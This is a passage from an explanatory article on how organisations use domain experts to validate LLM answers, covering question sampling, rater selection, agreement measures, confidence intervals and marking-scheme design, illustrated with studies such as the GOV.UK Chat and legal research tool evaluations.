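# Using domain experts to validate LLM answers: protocol design, agreement between raters and small validation sets

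## What an expert validation measures

An expert validation tests a question-answering system by having people with professional knowledge of a subject mark a sample of the system's answers. Most such systems now use a large language model (LLM) to answer questions on medicine, tax, law or engineering in free text. The organisation that builds or buys the system wants to know how far to trust it, and usually gets a single figure, accuracy, which is the share of answers the experts judged right.

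Free-text answers are hard to mark without experts. A clerk or a script can mark a multiple-choice test from a key, but a paragraph about a drug interaction can be right in many different wordings, and it can be wrong because it omits one condition. Software can measure how similar the paragraph is to a reference answer (one prepared in advance), but two similar answers may differ in truth or safety, as *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of marking methods, points out. Lay readers may find an answer coherent and reassuring and miss a dangerous omission. Yet *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) cites an earlier overview of research on machine-written text in which only 28% of the studies used domain experts.

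Suppose an organisation asks two experts to mark its system's answers to 100 specialist questions, working separately. Each question together with its answer is an item. Both experts accept 82 items and both reject 8. They split on the other 10, so their percent agreement, the share of items to which they give the same mark, is 90%. The organisation then sends the 10 splits to adjudication, in which the two experts discuss them or a further expert decides. Three of the 10 are judged correct, which brings the total to 85, and the organisation reports an accuracy of 85%.

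### The steps of a validation

Most of the decisions behind that 85% fall before any expert reads an answer. In order, the work runs as follows:

1. State the claim: which version of the system, whose questions, and what counts as a right answer.
2. Draw the questions from those that the claim is about.
3. Choose experts who can judge them.
4. Set the marking task, meaning the scale, the written instructions and the material that each expert sees.
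5. Have the experts mark independently, without sight of each other's marks.
6. Measure their agreement, with some allowance for agreement by luck.
7. Settle the splits.
8. Estimate the accuracy and the uncertainty around it.
9. Report the figure together with how it came about.

*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviews 142 studies and divides human evaluation into three phases: planning; implementation and adjudication; and scoring and review. Its example is an imagined hospital that wants to test machine-written summaries of emergency notes. Seven evaluators receive two hours of training and mark ten summaries as a trial. After they discuss where they differed and the hospital revises the instructions, they spend two weeks on the full set.

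The first two steps deserve more care than they usually get, because they determine what the final figure measures. For example, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports on the British government's assistant, which uses official guidance to answer questions. Its accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, as judged by subject experts and automated tools together. Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, and many of the "inaccurate" answers dealt with some parts of a question and missed others. A more lenient rule would have produced a higher figure from the same answers. The team's own criteria, in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026), list factual accuracy and factual completeness separately.

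The choice of questions can also change the figure. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a body of British tax specialists, tried the same assistant on common tax questions. Its testing was more limited than the government's, but suggested that the assistant was less than 90% reliable. The two results need not conflict, because accuracy across all topics is an average and accuracy on tax may well be lower.

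### Four uses of the same exercise

Organisations validate LLM answers for at least four purposes, and a set of items that suits one purpose can be a poor fit for another.

The simplest use of expert validation is to estimate accuracy. The questions should be a random sample of those people actually ask, with easy and hard ones in their natural proportions. Developers looking for faults often include many difficult cases, which is sensible for their purpose but makes the resulting percentage useless as an estimate of accuracy. The number of questions needed depends on how much uncertainty the organisation can accept.

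A validation can test whether a system meets a required level of accuracy. For example, a hospital might decide to deploy a system only if its accuracy exceeds 80%. Before the marking starts, the hospital has to set that threshold, the score that will count as passing, and the risk it will accept of approving an inadequate system. With 100 questions, a system whose true accuracy is exactly 80% has about a one-in-eight chance of scoring 85 or better, just because of which questions were chosen.

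To compare two systems, the organisation should ask both the same questions and hide from the experts which system wrote which answer. Only questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong provide evidence about which is better, and a set of 100 may contain only a dozen or two of these.

The remaining use is to check an automatic grader, an LLM that marks answers in place of a person. The experts' marks test the grader, and the accuracy of the answering system is secondary. The practice has become common in research. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed papers from the main language-technology conferences and found that the share using both people and LLM judges on the same criteria rose from 4% at one large conference in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025.

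*RobustMAD* (2026), a test of small models that detect industrial defects, had five experts check its grader on 370 questions, a random 5% of the open-ended ones. For each question, the experts saw the reference answer, the model's answer, and the grader's score with its explanation, then marked whether they agreed with the score. They agreed 93.8% of the time. This figure measures how often experts accepted the grader's score, and it may overstate the grader's accuracy because people who see a verdict first tend to drift towards it. *RobustMAD* acknowledges this risk and accepts it to spare the experts from assigning five separate scores to every answer.

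A set drawn to estimate accuracy is often a weak test of a grader. In the example of 100 answers, a grader that approved every answer would match the experts' final marks on 85 of them. Only the 15 wrong answers could show that it was failing, so a set for testing graders needs more wrong answers than a random sample of a good system's answers will contain. The grader may also need a separate check on each criterion, as the medical benchmark *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends. *AI Consilium* cites a comparison of five LLM judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

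### Reliability and validity

Two experts who give the same marks are reliable, but their marks are valid only if they are correct and measure the thing that matters. Measures of agreement assess only reliability. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes them as quantifying the extent to which several people apply the same labels to the same items.

One of the tax specialists' test questions shows how experts can agree and still be wrong. Asked whether capital gains tax would arise if someone gave a house to a sister, GOV.UK Chat answered that it would not. But British tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may well be due. If two experts both mistakenly applied the rule for gifts between spouses, which normally trigger no immediate charge, they would both mark the answer right. No later step would catch the mistake, because only items on which the experts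 disagree go to adjudication.

Experts can also agree on a mark that is defensible but irrelevant to the claim being validated. Another test question asked whether a person with a pension of £33,000 would have to repay their winter fuel payment. The chatbot's answer began by saying they would not. That may be correct, but it depends on the person's total taxable income, and a reader who stops at the first sentence will not learn this. Two experts told to check the facts might both accept the answer, while two told to judge whether a pensioner could safely act on it might both reject it. Both pairs would be perfectly reliable, and which one measured the right thing depends on the stated claim.

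Agreement still provides some evidence about the experts' errors. If every item has a correct mark, one expert was wrong in each of the 10 splits in the running example, so at least 10 of the 200 marks were errors. The total could be higher, because splits don't reveal errors that both experts made. Both experts accepted 82 of the 85 answers, and no one checked those 82 again.

Pursuing agreement for its own sake also carries some risk. Tam and colleagues advise teams to revise the instructions, retrain the evaluators and repeat the marking until agreement reaches a set level. This fixes vague instructions, but it would work just as well at teaching every evaluator the same mistake. Vague or shifting definitions are a problem in this literature. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) compared 71 studies and found that "usefulness"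 meant relevance in some, completeness in others and clarity in still others.

### Where the uncertainty in the figure comes from

If the organisation ran its validation again next month, it would probably not get 85. The score could change with the questions drawn, the experts who mark the answers, the errors those experts make, and variation in the system's own answers.

The 100 items are a sample from a larger population, such as all the questions that staff will put to the system over the coming year. The organisation cares about accuracy in the population but can observe it only in the sample, and another 100 questions would have been a little easier or harder.

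A confidence interval expresses sampling uncertainty as a range. For 85 correct answers out of 100, one good method gives a 95% interval of roughly 77% to 91%. The 95% describes how the method performs over many repetitions. If the organisation repeatedly drew 100 new questions from the same population and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true accuracy. A single validation can't show whether its own interval does. The 95% holds only if the questions were chosen at random. If a manager picked 100 questions that seemed interesting, the formula would still give an interval, but it would be hard to say what population it describes.

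Sometimes the questions in the test are the only ones of interest, as with a fixed list that every supplier must answer. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the exact questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is accuracy across all similar questions. Uncertainty intervals for generalised accuracy are wider because they also account for which questions happened to be sampled.

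The result can change even when the list of questions is fixed, because an LLM may answer the same question differently when asked again. NIST gives the example of two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of LLMs averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, and the questions differed more from one another. On problems that ask whether an argument is logically valid, more of the variation came from models giving inconsistent results on the same question. A validation that asks each question only once cannot distinguish these patterns. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, a 2024 review, found that about 70% of the studies with professional markers never repeated a question.

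The choice of experts affects the result more than the headline accuracy figure shows. If the organisation had hired only one of its two experts, the reported accuracy could have been anything from 82% to 92%, depending on which of them had accepted the split items. Yang and colleagues found that expert panels generally had five members or fewer, and warn that one person's judgement weighs heavily on the result in panels that small.

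Finally, the reported score includes any errors the experts share. If they wrongly accepted 4 of the 82 answers they agreed on, and every other final mark was correct, the system got 81 answers right rather than 85.

The usual confidence interval accounts only for the sampling of questions and, when the system answers each question once, for variation in its answers. It treats the experts' final marks as correct. The same marks would give the same range of 77% to 91% even if the two experts had been careless, or if another pair would have applied a stricter standard.

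### Why the sets are small

Organisations tend to stop at a hundred items or so despite this uncertainty. In the medical review just mentioned, 64% of the studies with professional markers used 50 questions or fewer, and another 17% used 51 to 100. Tam and colleagues also found that most studies had people mark 100 outputs or fewer.

Validation sets are small mainly because experts' time is limited. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical test set, budgeted an hour of physicians' time per case: 30 minutes to create it and 15 for each of two reviewers. The physicians' pay came to about 11,000 yen a case. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours writing marking schemes, nearly 18 minutes for each one accepted. Marking an answer may take more or less time than either job, but these figures give a sense of scale. At 15 minutes an item, two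 experts who each mark every item need 50 hours in total for 100 items and 500 hours for 1,000. Tired experts also mark worse, so a longer list may make the results more precise but less valid.

Organisations with enough staff can score larger sets. The Government Digital Service team scored 1,084 question-answer pairs by hand in one pilot of GOV.UK Chat. But evaluators seem to choose the number of items by habit at least as often as by calculation. Tam and colleagues recommend 100 items for most health uses and at least 130 for the riskier ones, and they took both figures from the upper range of sample sizes in earlier studies. Among the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read in full, the median sample was 170, and none had used a power analysis, the standard calculation of how many items a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends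 first setting how much uncertainty is acceptable for the decision, then calculating the number of items from that.

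## Choosing the questions and the experts

An accuracy figure depends on which questions were asked and who marked the answers. When the organisation with 85 right answers out of 100 tells its board that the system is 85% accurate, the board will assume that this applies to the questions staff really ask, and that any competent specialist would mark the answers the same way. This is true only if the 100 questions are representative of the staff's questions and the two experts are representative of other specialists. The questions and the experts are both samples, but most organisations treat only the questions as a sample.

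### The population the figure speaks for

A validation needs a written description of its population that states whose questions it covers, on what subjects and over what period. "Questions that caseworkers put to the assistant between January and June" is specific enough to sample from, unlike "tax questions". The description also has to cover details that can change the result. If 300 people ask about the same filing deadline, the organisation can count the question 300 times, which measures how often users get a right answer, or once, which measures how much of the subject the system handles correctly. It also has to decide whether to keep questions outside the system's remit, where the right response is to decline, and what to do with follow-up questions that make no sense without the earlier conversation. Any of these choices is defensible if the reported claim matches it.

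The sampling frame is the list from which the organisation draws its questions, and it rarely matches the population exactly. A pilot's log contains only questions from people who volunteered, and last year's log contains none about this year's rules. Before launch there is no log, so teams use helpdesk emails or search terms, although people may write more fully to a colleague than in a chat window.

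### Where the questions come from

Drawing questions at random from real user logs supports the strongest claim about accuracy. The measured accuracy, with its confidence interval, applies to all the logged questions, and to future ones as long as people keep asking similar things. However, a random sample may contain few or no questions of a rare but dangerous kind. If 2% of a hospital's questions concern drug doses for children, a random sample of 100 will contain about two of them, and has a 13% chance of containing none.

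In a stratified draw, the organisation divides the sampling frame into groups, called strata, by topic, risk or type of user, and draws questions at random from each. It can then take more questions from a small, risky stratum than its share of the traffic would supply. It can report accuracy for each stratum and, after correcting for the uneven draw, overall accuracy.

Experts can write the questions themselves, and sometimes they must because no logs of users' questions exist or privacy rules prevent their use. Experts know which points matter and can choose questions that have a settled answer. But they tend to write complete questions in the correct terms, while users often leave out the fact on which the answer depends. Accuracy on expert-written questions therefore applies only to questions of that kind and can't be converted into accuracy on users' questions.

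Deliberately hard cases support even narrower claims: that the system fails in a particular way, or that a new version no longer does. But if a team retests the system on questions it got wrong last month, the score will probably improve even if nobody has changed anything, because an LLM's answers vary from one run to the next and some of last month's failures were due to chance.

### Reweighting a stratified sample

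Suppose 90% of the questions in an organisation's log are routine and 10% are high-risk. The organisation draws 50 of each, and the experts accept 47 of the routine answers and 38 of the high-risk ones.

| Stratum | Share of real questions | Items marked | Judged right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 50 | 47 | 94% |
| High-risk | 10% | 50 | 38 | 76% |

The raw total of 85 out of 100 understates the accuracy users will see, because high-risk questions make up half the sample but only a tenth of real questions. To correct for this, the organisation multiplies each stratum's accuracy by its share of real questions and adds the results: 0.90 × 94% + 0.10 × 76% = 92.2%.

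The organisation also has to weight the uncertainty by stratum. Each stratum's variance is its accuracy times its error rate, divided by its number of items. The organisation multiplies each variance by the square of the stratum's share, then adds the results. The standard interval is then about 6 points either side of 92.2%. A simple random sample of 100 with the same accuracy would have given about 5 points, so the extra high-risk items slightly reduce overall precision. However, they give the organisation an estimate for the high-risk stratum of 76%, give or take 12 points, based on 50 items instead of the ten or so that a simple random sample would have included.

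The shares usually come from a count of questions in the log. If high-risk questions made up 20% of the traffic, the same marks would give an overall figure of 90.4%. When nobody knows the shares, it is more honest to report each stratum separately and give no overall figure.

### A case from legal research

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) evaluated three commercial legal research tools, which search a database of legal material before answering, and the general-purpose model GPT-4. Vendors had advertised such tools as free, or nearly free, of invented law. The products have changed since the spring of 2024, so the results are now of historical interest, but several parts of the method are still worth copying.

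The set contained 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions on doctrine, case holdings and bar exam material, and 70 were about points of law that differ between jurisdictions or have changed over time. Another 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers took 20 questions word for word from an existing test set and 20 from a bar exam course, and wrote or adapted the other 162.

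Magesh and colleagues chose these proportions both to represent real legal research and to probe known weaknesses of language models. Accuracy was highest on the questions with a false premise and lower on the categories closest to lawyers' daily work, so a different mix would have produced a different overall accuracy figure. The best tool, Lexis+ AI, answered 65% of the questions accurately, a figure they describe as a share of their own queries. A law firm that knew what its lawyers ask could reweight the results by category, as in the two-stratum example.

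Under the coding rules, an answer was correct if it was relevant and contained no false statement. It was accurate if the markers also found that its cited sources supported its main claims. A false statement, or a citation that did not support its claim, made the answer a hallucination. The markers classed refusals and correct answers without citations as "incomplete". An answer that dealt with only part of the question could still be correct, a more lenient rule than GOV.UK Chat's assessors applied. But one false statement was enough to fail an answer, so longer answers had more chances to fail. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI.

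The researchers registered the whole set of questions on 22 March 2024, before they ran it, to guard against choosing questions by their results. They disclosed that they had already tried one question. During the evaluation, they reworded some questions to draw out a factual answer, as the registration allowed, and marked these in the data.

### Unseen questions and a fixed system

Registration stops evaluators from picking favourable questions, but the system's builders may still have seen them. A question leaks when the builders have used it, or a near copy, to improve the system. In the simplest case, a team tries its prompt on 100 questions, fixes the failures, and then reports the accuracy on the same 100. That accuracy will be high, but it will be a poor guide to how the system does on new questions.

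Test answers can also leak through the documents a system searches. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CDTD-Agent*, tested a system that drafts diabetes treatment plans using textbooks, guidelines and 183 stored patient cases. They checked that the 183 cases included neither their test patient nor a follow-up record of that patient under a separate entry. A team validating a helpdesk assistant might similarly look for old tickets that contain the test questions and their answers.

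It is best to draw the validation set early and keep it from the developers until the system is finished. Once they have read the system's failures on the set and fixed them, the set has become development data, and measuring accuracy again requires new questions. Published questions, such as the 40 ready-made ones in the legal set, are also risky because they may be in the LLM's training data.

The system must also stay fixed, because the measured accuracy applies only to the version tested. A version includes the underlying model, its instructions and settings, and the document collection as it stood on the day. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool after the legal evaluation was complete, and Magesh and colleagues state that their results do not cover it. They could name a dated version of GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues could not name the version of one product they compared,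 a consumer chatbot whose maker does not disclose which model is running, and they had not kept the exact settings of their own system, so their run cannot be repeated exactly. An organisation that buys its system should ask the supplier to keep the version unchanged during the validation and to report any later changes.

### Who should mark the answers

A job title is only a rough guide to whether someone can judge an answer. A tax barrister may know less than a payroll clerk about the questions payroll clerks ask. Current practice also matters, because guidance changes and people who have left the work may not notice. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, clinicians rated written replies to patients without being told whether a therapist or an LLM had written them. Five raters described themselves as clinically inactive, and they tended to favour the LLM's replies more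 than the other raters did. The difference never exceeded one point on a five-point scale, and five raters are too few to support a firm conclusion, but it is easy to record who is still practising and check whether their ratings differ.

An organisation can find specialists through professional networks or recruitment services. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) mentions Sermo for doctors and Respondent for legal experts. The organisation will learn more about a candidate from a short trial on items whose correct marks are already settled than from a CV.

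The panels in health research, which usually have five members or fewer, are also narrow. In 51 of the 71 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, clinicians from a single specialty did all the marking. Only five studies used clinicians from several specialties, and nine, all in public health, mixed clinicians with other people such as patients, students or laypersons. Of the 68 studies whose panels could be classified, 22 had only one or two evaluators. A single-specialty panel gives depth when the questions are equally narrow, but everyone on it may overlook the same thing in an answer about a patient with diabetes and failing kidneys.

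Yang and colleagues also found studies in which clinicians rated qualities outside their expertise, such as whether an answer was comprehensible, empathetic or suitable for patients. A cardiologist can judge whether a paragraph on blood thinners is true, but is poorly placed to judge whether a frightened patient will understand it. The remedy is to have specialists judge truth and safety, and people like the intended readers judge clarity. Tam and colleagues describe studies that did something similar, with lay evaluators judging helpfulness alongside the clinicians.

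Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid, because the people who know the subject and have time to spare often work on the system. Developers want the system to pass, and they know what an answer was meant to say, so they will read that meaning into a vague sentence. A critic who set out to expose the system's faults wants it to fail. Magesh and colleagues used their own legal expertise to mark answers in a study that tested vendors' claims, and had a fourth person re-mark some of the answers from the written rules alone as a check. Zhang and colleagues evaluated a system that a company had helped them build, but the 30 clinicians who scored the plans did not know the source of each one. Hiding the source reduces the harm a conflict can do, but it does not replace having at least one marker with no stake in the result.

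Using colleagues as raters raises a milder form of the same problem. Tam et al. found that most studies of tasks aimed at clinicians recruited evaluators from within one institution. People who trained together and follow the same local protocol will agree more often than strangers from the same profession, and their agreement may partly reflect local habits.

Experts should be paid for their time, at a rate that does not depend on the verdict. Payment per item encourages them to rush, especially through the long answers that most need attention. An hourly rate with an expected pace avoids this but makes the budget less certain. Tam and colleagues report that studies of clinical decision support, where a wrong answer can do most harm, had a median of two evaluators and 22 outputs, compared with four evaluators and 48 outputs for patient education. Cost probably explains the difference. They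 suggest that the riskier work needs better qualified people, who are harder to find and more expensive.

### Sharing out the items

After choosing the experts, the organisation has to decide which items each one marks. If every expert marks every item, the organisation can compare them on the same material and see each disagreement, but it has to pay for a full set of marks from each expert. Assigning each item to only one expert covers many more items for the same money. However, the organisation then can't see where experts disagree, or tell whether an expert who rejected 30% of the answers was strict or was given worse answers.

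A middle option is partial overlap, where most items go to one expert and some go to two or more. In the legal evaluation, for example, one of three people marked each answer. A fourth person marked a random 48 of the answers, spread across tools and types of question, without seeing the earlier labels or talking to the others. The fourth person's label matched the original on 85.4% of the 48, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77.

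How these designs affect the precision of the accuracy depends on three sources of variation. Items differ, since the system gets some right and others wrong. Experts differ in severity, meaning that some accept a larger share of answers than others would from the same set. The residual is everything else, chiefly an expert's reaction to a particular item and plain slips. If K experts each mark all n items, and the accuracy is the average of their marks, then

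variance of mean accuracy = item variance/n + rater variance/K + residual/(nK).

The rater variance is divided only by the number of experts. Adding items does not reduce it, because a strict expert stays strict however many items they rate.

To estimate the size of the effect, take plausible values of 0.0775 for the item variance, 0.0475 for the residual variance and 0.0025 for the variance of the experts' severity, which is a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. These add up to 0.1275, the variance of a single mark when 85% of answers are right, and they imply that two experts agree on 90% of items, as in the running example. Now suppose three experts share 100 items. Each item gets only one mark, so the residual is divided by n only. Items and residual together contribute 0.125/100 = 0.00125, which alone gives a standard error of 3.5 points and a half-width of 7 points for the 95%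 interval. Severity adds 0.0025/3 = 0.00083, which raises the standard error to 4.6 points and the half-width to 9.

The difference is much larger at 1,000 items, where the interval has a half-width of 2.2 points if it ignores severity and 6.1 if it includes it. With only three experts, adding items cannot bring the half-width that includes severity below 5.7 points. Having all three experts mark all of the original 100 items would reduce it only from 9 points to about 8, for three times the work.

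A spread of 5 points is an assumption, and one validation with two experts can hardly test it. In the running example, 90% agreement is equally consistent with two equally severe experts who each accepted 87 answers and with a pair who accepted 92 and 82. So the organisation should look at each expert's acceptance rate as well as how often they agree.

Variance in severity between experts belongs in the calculation only if the claim is about more than the experts who took part. "Judged right by our two senior pharmacists" is a claim about those two, so their standard can be taken as given. If the claim is "right, as a qualified pharmacist would judge it", the two are a very small sample of pharmacists.

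We can also use the formula to compare ways of using a fixed amount of expert time. The table keeps the same variances and assumes a total of 200 marks, divided evenly among the experts.

| Design | Items | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts, both marking everything | 100 | 9.3 points |
| Four experts, two marks per item in rotating pairs | 100 | 7.9 points |
| Four experts, one mark per item, with 40 items marked twice | 160 | 7.3 points |
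| Four experts, one mark per item | 200 | 6.9 points |

The usual design, in which two experts both mark everything, is the least precise. Moving from two experts to four improves precision more than any later change in the table, and it requires no extra marking, only recruiting and briefing two more people. The third design is almost as precise as the fourth and keeps 40 items on which to measure agreement. However, it leaves 120 answers with only one opinion, so where a single wrong "accept" could hurt someone, two marks on every item may be worth the wider interval. The half-widths account for severity and chance, but not for mistakes that the experts share.

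### Generalizability theory

In educational testing, this kind of calculation is called generalizability theory. It starts with a G study (a generalizability study), usually a pilot in which several raters mark the same items. The analyst uses it to estimate how much variance comes from items, from raters and from their interaction. In a D study (a decision study), the analyst then puts other numbers of items and raters into the formula to see what each design would achieve. *Beyond classical metrics*, an account of the theory for psychophysiology, explains that the analyst must first state the "universe of generalization", the set of conditions to which the result is meant to extend, such as two particular pharmacists or all pharmacists.

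*AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* reports such an analysis for ten faculty members who judged exam questions by the Angoff method, in which each judge estimates what percentage of barely competent candidates would answer a question correctly. Differences between questions accounted for 18% of the variance, differences in judges' general severity for 16%, and judges rating particular questions differently for the remaining 65%. The variance component for severity was 52.64, a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. This task differs from marking answers right or wrong, but a guess of 5 points does not seem pessimistic for a panel of specialists.

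The study also reports a generalizability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises from 0.530 with four judges to 0.849 with twenty. This coefficient can mislead anyone who wants to estimate accuracy, because it measures how consistently a panel ranks the questions. A judge who is 7 points too harsh on every question changes the average score without affecting the ranking. With ten judges, differences in severity alone leave the average uncertain by about 4.5 points either way.

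The best use of extra effort depends on where the variance comes from. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compared human and AI scoring and found that scores became more reliable as each writer completed more tasks. Two human raters and two tasks gave a reliability coefficient of 0.81. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applied generalizability theory to LLM judges, though the arithmetic is the same for human judges. On 141 safety items with three judges, the choice of judge produced 44% of the variance in the average score, more than the items did. In simulations, confidence intervals that ignored the variance from judges contained the true value less often as items were added, because they narrowed around an average that was off by the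 judges' bias.

An analyst can also try to adjust the marks for each expert's severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) summarises many-facet Rasch models, which estimate a rater's severity separately from the difficulty of the task and the quality of the work. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) apply this family of methods to human marks of AI output in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*. The method needs experts to have marked some of the same items, or to be linked through a chain of colleagues who have, which is another reason to give experts some items in common. It also adjusts everyone towards the panel's average, so the marks from a panel of three lenient experts will still be lenient after adjustment.

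### Thirty clinicians and one patient

A study can also have many experts but few cases. Zhang and colleagues asked 30 senior clinicians to rate six treatment plans, four from AI systems and two from physicians, for one patient with complicated type 2 diabetes. The clinicians scored each plan on eight criteria and often disagreed. For individual clinicians' scores, the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for numerical scores on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.045 for diagnostic consistency to 0.771 for the appropriateness of Western medical treatment. For the average of all 30 clinicians' scores, it ranged from 0.585 to 0.990.

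A value of 0.990 means that another 30 clinicians of the same kind would give these six plans nearly the same average scores, but it gives no information about other patients. In the formula, K is 30 and n is 1, so the rater variance almost vanishes while the item variance keeps its full size. Zhang and colleagues call their findings "scenario-specific" and ask for studies with more cases. The same 30 readings could have covered ten patients with three clinicians each, which would have given less certainty about any one patient but some information about patients in general.

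### More items or more marks per item

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studies how to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and ratings per item. It uses a simulation fitted to real human judgements, such as whether a comment was toxic or a tweet was about a job. The simulation tests which division most reliably reveals the difference between a model that answers like the human raters and one that is slightly worse.

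The best number of ratings per item depended on the measure. For plain accuracy against a majority vote, one or very few ratings per item usually worked best. In one simulation with a total of 2,500 toxicity ratings, the better model came out ahead 86% of the time when 2,500 items had one rating each, but only 23% of the time when ten items had 250 each, presumably because ten items produce so many ties. Measures that compare the whole spread of opinion often needed more than ten ratings per item.

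In *Building better AI benchmarks*, which presents the work to a wider public, Korn and Welty (2026) write that one, three or five raters per item are often not enough. The advice to use more than ten raters applies where the range of opinion is itself of interest, as with offensive language. For questions that have an answer, such as whether a gift of a house is taxable, the same research supports using more items rather than more raters.

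The 2025 simulation has a limitation that matters a great deal for small panels. It treated every rating as independent, as if each came from a new person, so it couldn't represent a rater who was strict throughout. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, removed that assumption by using data that recorded who gave each rating. For comments that people had rated in batches of 20, keeping the batches together in the simulation raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. One rating per comment was still the most economical choice.

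Those comments came from a pool of more than 17,000 raters, so the ratings reflected many people's standards even with only one per comment. With one mark per item, an expert panel's marks may reflect the standards of only two or three people. For a team with a fixed budget and questions that have right answers, the evidence therefore favours spending on more items and more experts before more marks per item, while keeping enough double marking to see how the experts differ.

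## Designing the marking task

Two competent tax advisers asked to "mark whether this answer is right" can disagree about an answer that leaves out an exception. One fails it for the omission, and the other passes it because everything in it is true. Before the experts mark the 100 answers, the organisation has to decide what they will judge, what scale they will use, whether they will mark whole answers or smaller parts, and what material they will see. Any of these decisions can change the measured accuracy by several percentage points.

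### What to judge

Experts can apply a criterion more consistently if the guide defines it as a fault to look for.

| Criterion | The answer fails if |
|---|---|
| Correctness | it contains a false statement, or presents a disputed point as settled |
| Completeness | it leaves out something without which the reader would probably act wrongly |
| Relevance | it answers a different question, or hides the answer among unrelated material |
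| Harm | a reader who followed it could suffer loss or injury |
| Support | a source it cites does not back the claim attached to it |

Experts still need judgement to apply the definition of completeness, but the definition limits what they can count as missing. Without it, a specialist asked whether an answer is "complete" can always think of something to add.

Tam and colleagues offer a much longer list, called QUEST, drawn from the studies in their review. It groups 17 dimensions under five principles, which concern the quality of the information, the system's understanding of the question and its reasoning, the tone of the answer, the harm it might do, and how much users trust it. Quality of information covers accuracy, relevance, currency, comprehensiveness, consistency, agreement with established facts, and usefulness. Each dimension comes with a definition, the usual way of marking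 it, and a sample question for evaluators.

QUEST works best when a study selects only the dimensions that suit its task. In the emergency notes example, the clinicians prioritized accuracy and comprehensiveness over currency. Some dimensions can't be judged from a single reading. An expert can't assess consistency, for instance, without seeing the system answer the same question again. Other dimensions overlap. QUEST relates omission to accuracy and completeness to comprehensiveness, so a missing warning might count against an answer twice, or not at all if each expert assumes it belongs under the other heading. The marking guide therefore needs to specify where each kind of fault goes.

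Long lists of criteria also increase the number of judgements each expert has to make. In *Evaluating the appropriateness and safety of generative AI in delivering lifestyle guidance*, five heart-rhythm specialists judged four answers to each of 20 questions on ten criteria, which comes to 800 judgements per specialist.

If the organisation wants a single accuracy figure from several criteria, it needs a rule for combining them. When 93 of 100 answers pass on each of correctness, completeness and relevance, the number that pass all three can range from 79, if no answer fails more than one criterion, to 93, if the same seven answers fail every time.

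Satisfaction is a poor substitute for any of these criteria. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians to rate answers to questions from their own practice. The physicians' satisfaction did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature the answers cited.

### Right or wrong, grades and checklists

Marking each answer right or wrong gives an accuracy directly, but it counts a misquoted form number the same as a dangerous dose. The simplest remedy is to keep the two-way mark and have the expert record the severity of each fault separately. The heart-rhythm specialists did this, using mostly two-way marks and a three-level scale for possible harm, from mild to severe or deadly.

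A graded scale records how good an answer is. In *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, five gynaecologists marked 90 answers about human papillomavirus on scales with every point defined. For accuracy, 5 meant completely correct, 4 allowed minor omissions, 3 meant partly correct with important limitations, 2 meant mostly incorrect, and 1 meant completely incorrect or seriously misleading. They separately recorded whether an answer contained a major error or could cause harm.

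Converting grades into an accuracy figure requires a cut-off. Suppose an expert gives our 100 answers 58 fives, 27 fours, 9 threes, 4 twos and 2 ones. The average is 4.35, but that doesn't show how many answers were right. The accuracy is 58% if only a 5 counts as right, 85% if a 4 also counts, and 94% if a 3 does too. An organisation that chooses the cut-off after seeing the marks can pick the figure it prefers, so it should write the cut-off into the guide before marking starts.

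The cut-off should apply to each expert's mark before the marks are combined. If one expert gives an answer 5 and the other gives it 3, the average of 4 passes, even though the experts disagree about whether the answer is right. Converting each mark to a pass or fail first makes the disagreement visible, so the answer can go to adjudication.

Finer grades may also add little except noise. The clinical study *CQA-EVAL*, described below, collapsed a five-point scale to three points because the distinction between "agree" and "partially agree" added variability and nothing useful. But graded marks keep information that a two-way mark loses, which can help reveal a small difference between two systems.

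With a checklist, someone lists in advance the points that a good answer to each question must contain, and the expert marks each point present or absent. This makes completeness much easier to judge and shows what was missing. Each answer gets a share of its points, so calculating accuracy again requires a rule for what counts as correct, such as having all the points or all the essential ones. Marking five points on each of 100 answers doesn't give 500 independent observations, because an answer based on a misreading of the question will miss most of its points together. A checklist also doesn't catch false statements that nobody anticipated, so it needs a separate mark for errors.

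### Pairwise preference and GDPval

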